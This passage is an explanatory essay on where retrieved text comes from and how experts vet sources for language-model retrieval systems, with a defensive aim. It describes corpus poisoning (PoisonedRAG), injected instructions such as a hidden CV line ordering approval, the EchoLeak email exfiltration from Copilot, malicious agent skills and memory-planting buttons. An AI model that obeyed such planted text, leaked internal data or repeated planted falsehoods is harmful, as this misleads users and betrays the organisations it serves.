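# Provenance and Expert Vetting of the Sources Retrieved by Language Models

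## How outside text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and produces a plausible continuation. This lets it answer questions, write summaries and program code, and also take actions such as sending an email, where software lets its output set off other programs. Training gives the model a large stock of general knowledge, which then stays fixed. Newer or more private information, such as last month's clinical guideline or a company's own manual, has to be added to the context at the moment of use. Many systems therefore fetch text from document stores, the web, other programs, or notes saved earlier. Provenance is the history of that text, meaning who supplied it, from where and when, and what anyone has done to it since. Expert vetting means that people who know the subject decide which sources a system may use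 and later check that those sources are still suitable. Both matter for safety because whoever writes the fetched text gains some influence over the answer or the action.

### One question through a retrieval system

Outside text usually reaches a language model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds text relevant to a question and places it in the context before the model answers. LangChain, a company that makes software for building such systems, publishes a tutorial that follows one question, "What is task decomposition?", through the whole process. The collection, meaning the stored documents from which the system retrieves, contains only a blog post on AI agents that Lilian Weng published in June 2023.

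To load the essay, a small program first downloads its web page and keeps only the title, header and body, a total of 43,131 characters. A second program splits this text into 66 passages, also called chunks, of about 1,000 characters, with an overlap of up to 200 characters between neighbours. The text is split because long documents may not fit whole into the model's context, and even when they do, models can struggle to find a detail in a very long input.

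An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answer, then turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. The embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, so a question about splitting a big job into steps should land near a paragraph on task decomposition even if they share few words. The system stores each embedding with its passage in an index, and all of this happens before anyone asks a question.

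When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers q. The system compares q with the embedding d of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' lengths. With lists of only two numbers, a question at (1, 0) would score 0.8 against a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against one at (0, 1). The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the top k. LangChain's example sets k to 2, so two of the 66 passages go into the context with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

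That formula has no term for truth, age or authorship. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, point out that the answer's quality and safety depend on a choice the system makes using only embeddings. The system retrieves a passage because it resembles the question, and the model then generally treats it as evidence. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending retrieval, describes RAG as trusting what it retrieves by default.

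### Where the supplier drops out

Weng's name and the date appear in a line at the top of her page. After the software splits the page into 66 passages, only the first contains that line, and the two passages retrieved for the question both begin further down. The software does attach the web address to every passage. One version of LangChain's system puts that address in the context above each passage. The simpler version joins only the text of the passages, so the model receives no indication of their origin.

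Business systems may keep a little more information about a source. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), an account of an industry deployment, describes passages that carry an article number and a position within the article. An engineer can use these to find the article, but not to learn who wrote or last edited it. *MTRACE* (2025), a pipeline for multilingual texts from different periods, puts the article's title and identifier before the passages given to the model. Such labels can also help retrieval, since a paragraph on its own may contain nothing that identifies the paper it came from. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a large improvement in finding the right evidence after each research paper's title was added to its paragraphs before embedding.

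A document's title does not identify who supplied it. Kapelinski and Kreutz observe in *RAGtrap* that a conventional pipeline stores the text and its embedding but may keep no verifiable link to the party that supplied them. They call that party's stable name the source identity, as distinct from the address where the content was located. Two pages on one hijacked website have different addresses but the same source identity, while a forum thread has one address and perhaps hundreds of suppliers. Addresses also change owners. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite work on two image datasets in which US$60 worth of expired domain names would have bought control of 0.01% of each.

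RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes an IBM definition of provenance that covers how data moves through processes and transformations as well as who supplied it. For a passage, that would include its splitting from a longer document. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes two broad ways to establish provenance. Marking the data beforehand gives an explicit answer but requires changes to the system, while inferring the origin afterwards works on existing outputs but yields only a probability. For agents, which are models that software allows to take steps of their own, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any evidence for it.

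Curation means choosing, approving, updating and removing the sources a system may use. It can exist without provenance, and vice versa. For example, a hospital librarian may carefully pick every document in a collection but keep no record of doing so, and an automatic crawler can log the exact origin of a million pages that nobody has read.

### The other channels

Few people can add text to a fixed collection. The staff who run it can do so directly, and people whose documents they load do so indirectly. Other channels are less restricted.

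Live web search is the least controlled of these channels. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses the term "agentic RAG" for systems that call web search, company search or database queries as tools instead of looking up one prepared index. Deep-research agents split a question into many searches, then write a report with citations. Anyone with a website can add text to this channel, and so can anyone who posts a comment on a forum or wiki. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents and found that user-written pages made up 17 to 23% of the URLs retrieved. Retrieval could also be repetitive, with one agent retrieving the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

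Tool results come from any program that an agent calls. They may contain database rows, emails, calendar entries or file contents. Anyone who can write to a source that the tool reads can put text into its results, and for an inbox that includes strangers.

Instruction files work differently because people install them for the agent to follow. A coding agent may read a configuration file kept in the code repository. Other agents load "skills", which are written directions for a kind of task. In a newer edition of its tutorial, LangChain describes a skill that specifies which index to search and how to format citations. Anyone who can change the repository, or publish a skill that others install, can give instructions to the agents that use it.

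Stored memory consists of notes that an agent saved in an earlier session. The agent writes these notes from what it has read, so a sentence from a web page can reappear weeks later as the agent's own note. The sentence's origin is lost unless the system recorded it.

### Three faults in retrieved text

The most common fault appears to be text that is wrong or out of date, with no attacker involved. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce, and Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Even a reputable source can supply faulty text. For example, an outdated guideline passes every check of origin if it was retrieved from the body that issued it.

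A planted falsehood is a false statement that someone puts where a system will retrieve it, in order to change the system's output. For example, someone might praise an invented product in a forum that research agents often consult. An injected instruction is planted text containing a command for the model. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the screening system to approve it. Such a line need not assert anything false, so fact-checking would not expose it.

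Retrieved text may change how a model answers even when nobody planted it for that purpose. Weng's essay describes another program's response format, and LangChain warns that the model may answer in that format if a search returns that passage.

### Material to read and orders to follow

Text in a CV can work as an order because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token. David C compares the problem with an older one in databases, where attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. Developers solved that problem by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. Their developers use tags to mark the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools, and train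 models to rank them in that order, but the tags are part of the same stream.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal activity to see how much the tags matter. They wrapped identical pieces of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from that activity. Only the tag varied, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, where the style of the text affected the result more than the tags did. The classifier gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when they tagged the entire conversation as the user's.

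Models do not obey everything they read. In the same team's test of agents, plain injected commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on all models but one. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models recognise familiar attacks rather than track where text came from, and they cite exercises in which human testers got past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. This explanation seems likely, though a low success rate for known attacks is still useful to an operator.

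Conflicts between harmless instructions show a similar weakness. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models up to five incompatible instructions, from the operator, a repository file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one trial, each source specified a different way of writing field names, and the model followed the tool result. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the earlier one in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either, compared with 23 to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages. When an operator's policy at the very start conflicted with later instructions, every model in the Qwen families usually followed the later ones, while the gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they followed either. By a keyword count, under 3% of the replies mentioned the conflict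 or hedged about it, so a user would seldom learn about it. The study did not cover the large closed models, which may do better.

A model that only drafts text for a person to read will produce a bad draft if it follows an attacker's instruction. David C argues that once a model can call tools, designers should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### Hashes and signatures

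A hash function turns data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Kapelinski and Kreutz use, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always produce the same hash, changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If a system stores the hash of each passage on arrival, anyone can recompute it later to see whether the passage has changed. Any change breaks the match, so the comparison cannot distinguish a stray space from a forged paragraph. A hash alone also does not identify who supplied the passage, so if an intruder replaces both the passage and its stored hash, the check will not detect the change.

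A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a public one. Software uses the private key to compute a signature over the data, or over a record that contains its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Kapelinski and Kreutz stress that the signature on a passage certifies its origin but not its safety. A signature also does not guarantee that the signed parts belong together. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study update packages for devices that work offline. These packages contain ready-made embeddings along with the text, because embedding 950 passages on a Raspberry Pi 5 took about 29 minutes. A dishonest publisher can influence which passages rank first by putting a valid signature on harmless text and embeddings that do not match it.

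People who work on these problems disagree about which safeguard to rely on most. Supporters of expert vetting want subject experts to choose the sources and keep auditing them. Supporters of verified origin want every passage to carry a record of its origin that software can check, and want the system to use the passage according to that record. Others would search openly and have software judge the retrieved content, regardless of who supplied it.

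## What unreliable and planted sources do to answers and actions

Supporters of all three views accept that someone who can add text to a retrieval system can sometimes choose its answers, but they disagree about how often this happens outside a laboratory. Published figures range from about 1% of responses to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in which questions the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure.

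### Five passages among millions

Most later work on planted text starts from an experiment by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) in *PoisonedRAG*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They used three public collections, two of Wikipedia text (2.7 million and 5.2 million passages) and one, MS-MARCO, of 8.8 million passages from the web. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with a single factual answer, such as who runs OpenAI. GPT-4 invented a wrong answer to each question, and the team added five passages supporting that answer to the collection. They then asked the system the question in the ordinary way.

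Before the attack, a system using Google's PaLM 2 model answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection. Afterwards it gave the attacker's answer to 91 to 99% of them. Seven other models did about as badly, with the attack succeeding at least 88% of the time against each in the version that requires no knowledge of the retrieval software. An attempt counted as a success if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on one collection fell from 97 to 92%, so the automatic count was slightly too high.

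A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The first is that the system retrieves it. If p is the planted passage, q the question and d_k the genuine passage in the last of the k places in the context, then p gets in when

similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, d_k)

This is why millions of genuine passages gave so little protection. Passages about other subjects score too low to be retrieved, so adding more of them does not raise the score a planted passage needs. Only genuine passages that closely match the question can keep a planted one from being retrieved.

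The second condition is that the passage changes the answer once it is in the context. Zou and colleagues also ran simpler attacks that met one condition better than the other, and the results show how much each condition matters.

| Planted passages | Collection | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank high but make no false claim | Natural Questions | 100% | 3% |
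| Make a false claim, with no help in ranking high | MS-MARCO | 36% | 57% |
| Make a false claim, with no help in ranking high | Natural Questions | 48% | 69% |
| Make a false claim and rank high | Natural Questions | 96% | 97% |

For the result in the last row, the system retrieved five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually saw almost only planted text. We can therefore learn little from the 97% success rate about how a model weighs a false passage against a true one.

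The third row is more informative on that point. Planted passages took 48% of the places on average. If the attack had worked only when they took all five places, it could have succeeded on at most 48% of the questions. It succeeded on 69%, so for roughly a fifth of the questions the model gave the attacker's answer even though it also had genuine passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a later attack, limited to one planted passage per question, achieved better results than earlier attacks.

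Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot read the collection or query the model, but who must choose the question in advance and get text into the collection. For a collection built from the web, publishing a page may be enough. For one built from Wikipedia, the attacker could edit articles, and the team cites a conservative estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious editing. For a company's private collection, they suggest an insider could plant the text. Writing each passage took only about two requests to GPT-4 on average. The team tried several filters against planted text and judged them insufficient.

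### What has changed since 2024

All eight models in that experiment are now old, so the success rates may not apply to current ones. Newer models do seem better at ignoring commands. As a comparison, Zou and colleagues planted text that simply ordered the model to give a certain answer, which worked on 62 to 93% of questions. In the 2026 tests by Ye and colleagues, such commands almost always failed on all models but one. The tasks were different, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Progress against injected commands also may not carry over to planted falsehoods, which contain no command for a model to recognise.

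Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 try to separate effects that a single success rate combines. One of them, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), covers 1,911 answers from systems that run on modest hardware. It scores whether the model adopted the planted claim separately from whether the answer was correct, because a model can also fail by refusing to answer or by making a mistake of its own. It includes runs with no documents and runs with irrelevant ones to measure how much retrieval helped. It also checks how much of the intended corruption reached the text. Three methods of corrupting documents, set to the same nominal level, delivered very different amounts, so two studies that both report "30% corruption" may have corrupted their documents to very different degrees.

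The larger *RAGStress* (2026) puts 700 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to five retrieval systems under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 evaluations. Twelve of the conditions corrupt the documents in four ways, each at three levels of severity. Its designers predict that changing what a document means will do more harm than making it less useful, and that a model's own knowledge will not fully explain how well it handles corrupted documents.

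*RAGStress* measures how often the search returns no documents at all. This matters for interpreting any experiment of this kind because a badly damaged document may no longer match the question. If it drops out of the results, the model answers from memory, and severe corruption could look safer than subtle corruption simply because the model never saw the damaged document.

### One page about hot dogs

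In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, planted a false page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. The page described an invented championship in South Dakota and ranked real and made-up journalists.

According to Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the BBC's report, ChatGPT and two Google products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, were presenting the claims as fact within about 24 hours. They cited Germain's page and no independent source. Anthropic's assistant treated the claims as a possible joke and did not pass them on. Google told the BBC that its filters keep 99% of search results free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to detect and stop attempts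 at manipulation.

Gizmodo notes that Google's data showed practically no searches for Germain's topic, and presumably nobody else had written about it. In terms of the inequality above, his page had no closely matching genuine passage to beat. His test shows that one person can determine, within a day, what at least some assistants say about a topic nobody else has covered. It does not show that one page can displace good coverage of a subject that many people write about, and a single trial cannot give a success rate.

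Topics with few sources are common, though. There may be only a handful of pages about a new product, a small company or a private individual, and some of those topics are worth money to somebody. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that Google has extended its spam policies to attempts to manipulate AI answers, and points to a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

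### The dispute over state propaganda

Several research groups have tried to measure how much government propaganda gets into chatbots' answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the most widely cited figure. It reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the "Pravda network", a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected a deliberate tactic of flooding the web with false claims in the hope that they enter training data or the search indexes that chatbots use. It called this tactic grooming.

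Sankaran (2024), in *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, describes an earlier audit in which NewsGuard put 19 false narratives to ten chatbots in three ways. One prompt asked neutrally about the claim, another assumed it was true and asked for more, and the third came from a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation written. That audit also found that about a third of the responses repeated the propaganda. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the mix of prompts by saying that real users include all these kinds of people.

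The result is hard to apply to retrieval because it mixes neutral and leading questions with malign requests, and a chatbot can write propaganda on request without retrieving anything. In principle, a chatbot that handled every neutral and leading question perfectly but complied with every malign request would also score one third.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, make other criticisms of the March 2025 audit, saying that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, on 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, and got 416 responses. Five of the questions came from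 NewsGuard, three covered well-known and widely debunked claims, and five copied very specific claims that appeared only in Pravda stories.

Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. The distribution of citations is consistent with this explanation. None of the 96 responses about the three well-known claims cited a Pravda site, compared with 20 of 160 about the specific claims and 14 of 160 about NewsGuard's.

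This is good evidence that the question matters a great deal, but weaker evidence about intent. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of question, and that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk without aiming at neglected topics. But bulk publishing will fill neglected topics even without aiming at them, and propagandists have the most to gain where they face the least competition. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, herself describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information. The two sides seem to agree more about the mechanism than their headlines suggest.

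The remedy depends on the cause. If the main problem is a lack of reliable coverage, it helps to fund journalism on neglected subjects and to show a warning when a search finds little, as Alyukov and colleagues recommend. Blocking Pravda sites would leave a gap that other unreliable pages could fill.

Gemini supported false claims more often than the other chatbots, in 13.5% of its responses, and gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations to the network. Seventeen of the 21 false answers contained no Pravda link and may have come from other web pages, training or invention. Alyukov and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out invention, but they consider it unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answers.

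The sample of 416 also covers only 13 questions, each asked 32 times, all in English and on one day. The team calls the study preliminary.

Thirty of the citations did not support a falsehood, but even these were often unhelpful. Only one of the answers containing them explicitly identified the Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

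### Chatbots against ordinary search

Neither of those studies tested whether a person using a search engine would have done any better. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tried to find out. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes the 30 questions they wrote about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The narratives had all first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so they were probably too recent to be in many models' training data. One question assumed that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot corrected the mistake.

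On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three quarters of the time. NPR used a narrower definition of failure to compare them with search engines. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the narrative at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. Both cited or linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates.

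The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the search results themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few cases. Still, the products differed widely even though they all draw on the public web, which suggests that how a system uses its search results matters as well as what it finds.

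Some answers took into account who had supplied the information. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher whom NPR interviewed, described cases in which the chatbot found a correction that existed only in Turkish. A person searching in English would probably have missed it.

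Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. The objection about rarity applies to every audit discussed here. NewsGuard had already checked each narrative in NPR's questions, so a correction was probably online for many of them. In that respect, NPR's questions may have been easier than Alyukov's specific ones.

### Citing a source and repeating its claims

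Some higher figures come from counting citations alone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, examined which media AI tools cite on international conflicts (FDD, 2026). AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes the think tank's finding that state-aligned propaganda "appeared in 57 percent of responses". That count would include responses that cite a state broadcaster to report a government's claims or to contradict them.

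FDD acknowledges that chatbots use separate technologies to compose an answer and to select the sources it cites. A link under a sentence therefore does not prove that the linked page influenced the sentence, and an unreliable page may influence an answer without being cited.

Citation counts still help show where the exposure is. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources in answers about peace talks as in answers about Ukrainian refugees. The language of the question made little difference. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026) reported on researchers' findings about one such source. Because the European Union had already sanctioned the outlet, a system could in principle have caught it by checking each source's identity against a public list, without judging the content.

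| Test | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim, including some flagged repeats according to its critics | 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, from well-known claims to very obscure ones | Confirming the false claim | 5% of responses |
| FDD, March 2026 | Global conflicts | Citing state-aligned media | 57% of responses |
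| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 recent false narratives from three states | Debunking the narrative | About 75% for chatbots |

None of these numbers measures how often an ordinary user meets propaganda in a chatbot's answer. That would require a sample of real user questions, which the companies have but outside researchers mostly lack. The risk from planted propaganda looks small on well-covered subjects but rises on narrow questions, which users are also least able to check from general knowledge.

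Some people are willing to pay for this kind of influence. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarises an August 2026 *Guardian* report on a website that posed as an American think tank. Over nine days, the site published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, to try to make chatbots argue for Israel. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher who wrote about the operation, an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars through subcontracts from the Israeli government. This shows intent and cost, but not whether any chatbot changed its answers as a result.

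### When the model can act

An agent may act on planted text before anyone has read it. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. Aim showed that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send internal information to an outside server without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Expert vetting would have done little to prevent such an attack, since nobody can approve every incoming email in advance.

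Public registries of skills are easier to vet, because someone decides what to list. In early 2026 the security company Koi found several hundred malicious skills that real attackers had published on ClawHub, a registry for an agent called OpenClaw. Many were disguised as useful tools, and following their directions installed software that steals passwords. The number of listings does not show how many people installed one or what they lost.

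Text planted in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations. Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that some companies had put buttons on their websites offering an AI summary of the page. Pressing the button opened the visitor's assistant with a ready-made request, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found such requests from about 30 companies, apparently ordinary businesses looking for customers. These attempts do not prove that any assistant kept the note or that the note changed a later recommendation. If it did, the user would have no reason to connect the biased advice with the button.

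## The case for sources chosen and checked by experts

Thomas Germain got a false story about hot dogs into chatbots' answers just by publishing it on his own website, and the people behind the malicious skills on ClawHub only had to get them listed in its registry. In neither case had an expert on the subject decided beforehand that an assistant should rely on the text. Supporters of expert vetting want experts to make that decision before anyone asks a question.

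The main argument for expert vetting is that whether a source is sound often depends on facts outside its text. A retracted medical paper usually contains the same sentences it did before the retraction. An old dosing guideline may look just like the one that replaced it, and a drug comparison may read as independent even though a manufacturer paid for it. A pharmacist learns these things by following her field, but software that has only the passage cannot work them out, however capable it is. It could look some of them up, but then it would depend on another source that somebody has to trust.

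Vetting sources in advance also helps more people than checking individual answers, because a specialist who spends an afternoon assessing a series of guidelines improves every later answer that uses them. A system limited to approved sources can also tell users when it has found nothing reliable, as it could have done when asked about Germain's invented championship.

RAND likewise recommends filters that allow only vetted documents to be used in the answer, and suggests scoring documents by signals such as citation counts and the authors' institutions. These signals are easy to collect automatically, but a paper can keep its citations and its authors' university affiliations after it is retracted. Supporters of expert vetting would use such signals to choose which documents to review first, and have a person decide which to accept.

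### Building the list

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers its doctors' questions about blood thinners. The staff begin by listing the questions it should answer, such as the dose for an adult with kidney disease, and those it should decline, such as any about children. They need this list because a source can be good for one question but bad for another. A manufacturer's leaflet may be excellent on a drug's ingredients but a poor guide to whether a rival drug works better.

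They then list every candidate source and give each one an owner, a named member of staff responsible for it. An entry should cover the smallest unit that has a single editorial process. For example, "the health ministry's guidelines on blood thinners" is a useful entry, but "the health ministry's website" is too broad because it may let in press releases, drafts and public comments.

The next step is to agree on criteria for admitting sources, ideally before anyone looks at a particular source, so that nobody writes a rule to suit a favourite.

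| Criterion | What the reviewers find out | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Who wrote the text, and what qualifies them | A guideline with no named authors |
| Editorial control | Who can change the text, and who checks it first | A wiki that anyone can edit |
| Primary or secondary | Whether it reports original results or weighs other people's | One small trial that seems to settle a dose |
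| Date | When somebody last checked the content | A page with a new date and old advice |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid for it, and who gains from its conclusions | A comparison funded by one of the drugs' makers |

Whether a primary or secondary source is better depends on the question. For a safety warning issued yesterday, the regulator's own notice is the best source, because the warning is too recent to appear in any review. For a long-settled question about dosing, a guideline based on forty trials is usually safer than any one of them.

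Two people then apply the criteria to each source without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settles any dispute. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, similarly expects at least two people to decide independently whether each study belongs in a review, and to agree in advance on how to resolve disagreements. If the second reviewer can see the first verdict, she may go along with it, leaving the hospital with only one independent opinion.

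Every approval gets a review date, which should come sooner in a field that changes quickly. If nobody has reviewed the source by then, the software should probably stop using it. Otherwise, if a source's owner leaves the hospital and nobody notices, the source could stay in use for years without review.

Once the assistant is in use, it logs the questions it could not answer from approved sources, so the staff can learn which topics need more sources. They might not find out otherwise, since a busy doctor who gets no answer will just look elsewhere.

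Finally, when a publisher withdraws or replaces a document, the staff have to remove the old version everywhere. Its passages stay in the index after the file is deleted, and an agent may have saved a sentence from it. The staff can find all of these pieces only if each is still linked to the original document, so even a collection that relies entirely on expert judgement needs some record of provenance.

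### How much two reviewers agree

The hospital will want to know whether its two reviewers apply the criteria consistently. Suppose they judge 100 sources. They both accept 88 and both reject 2, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90, so their raw agreement is 0.90.

That sounds good, but each reviewer accepts 93 sources and rejects only 7. Two people who picked their seven rejections at random would still agree on about 87 sources on average. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

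κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Cohen calculated p_e by supposing that each reviewer decides at random but keeps her own overall rate of acceptance. If the two reviewers accept shares a and b of the sources, then

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.8698

κ = (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.23

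The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1. It has the same overall form but a different estimate of chance. With π as the average share that the two reviewers accept,

p_e = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.1302

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.1302) / (1 − 0.1302) ≈ 0.89

The same verdicts therefore score 0.23 on Cohen's scale and 0.89 on Gwet's. The scores differ because Cohen and Gwet estimated chance agreement differently. Cohen treated every verdict as a possible guess, and two people who guess "accept" 93% of the time will match very often. Gwet assumed that reviewers guess only on hard cases, and took a lopsided split between verdicts as a sign that few cases were hard. As the share of acceptances approaches 100%, Cohen's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 and Gwet's falls towards 0.

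Kappa is weak here because it depends heavily on a handful of sources. If two of the ten disputed sources, one from each side, had been joint rejections, kappa would have doubled to 0.46, while AC1 would have risen only to 0.91. Some statisticians prefer AC1 for this reason when one verdict is much more common than the other.

For vetting sources, though, I don't find 0.89 very reassuring. Two reviewers who each rejected seven sources at random would score about 0.85 on AC1. The hospital employs reviewers mainly to catch bad sources, and these two each rejected seven but agreed on only two of them. The hospital should keep all four counts alongside either statistic and have the reviewers discuss the ten sources they disagreed on, because the criteria are probably unclear.

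### Auditing a running system

A source can meet every criterion and still lead to bad answers, for example when the software retrieves an adult dose for a question about a child. An audit therefore starts from answers the system has given. The auditors draw a random sample and add cases from topics where a mistake would do the most harm. An expert judges whether each answer is correct and then, separately, whether each cited source should be relied on for that question.

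| | Sound source | Unsound source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No action | Remove or restrict the source before it causes an error |
| Wrong answer | Check what the system retrieved and how the model used it | Remove or restrict the source, and recheck other answers that cite it |

An auditor who gives one overall mark will tend to miss an unsound source behind a correct answer, because the source has not yet caused an error. Ideally, the person judging the source does not know whether the answer was correct.

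A model's citations may also omit some of the sources it consulted. OpenAI's *Web search*, the documentation for its search tool, describes a "sources" field that returns every web address the model consulted, often more than it cited. An auditor should check the full list in that field.

The expert records a reason with every verdict, because different faults need different changes to the list. "Superseded in March" means the hospital should load the new version and review that source more often. "Written for a different group of patients" means the source can stay, but only for some questions.

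The size of the sample determines what an audit can establish. If 200 randomly chosen answers contain no unsound source, the auditors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all answers have one (the usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size). This limit is useful for ordinary faults such as outdated pages, but much less useful against someone who targets a single question. If users ask that question once in every 10,000 queries, a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including it.

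### Why experts should check suppliers and changes

Reading random passages from the collection works even less well. Take a collection of 2,681,468 passages, about the size of the smaller Wikipedia collection that Zou and colleagues attacked, and suppose someone has planted five passages in it. An expert reads 3,000 passages chosen at random. Each planted passage has a chance of 3,000 / 2,681,468, or about 0.11%, of being among them, so the probability of finding at least one is

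P = 1 − (1 − 3,000 / 2,681,468)⁵ ≈ 0.0056

The expert's chance of finding a planted passage is about 0.56%, assuming she recognises one on sight. She would have to read about 347,000 passages for an even chance of finding one, and about 1.2 million for a 95% chance. Reading 1.2 million passages at a minute each would take roughly ten years of full-time work.

The odds improve when there is more planted text. With 500 planted passages, five for each of a hundred targeted questions, the same 3,000 would include at least one about 43% of the time. But five passages were enough to change the answer to a single question in most of Zou and colleagues' attempts.

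Experts can use those hours better by checking who supplies the text and what has changed. Five planted passages may all come from one new website or account, and a reviewer can then assess that supplier instead of reading 2.7 million passages. If the collection gains 3,000 new or edited passages a month, reviewers who read all of them will see every change, including the planted passages.

Checking suppliers works only if there are few enough to assess. Wikipedia has a vast number of contributors, many of them anonymous, so a team that loads its articles is relying on Wikipedia's own editors to check changes. Checking suppliers also does not catch an altered document from an approved source unless someone reviews the change.

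### Curation in medicine and government

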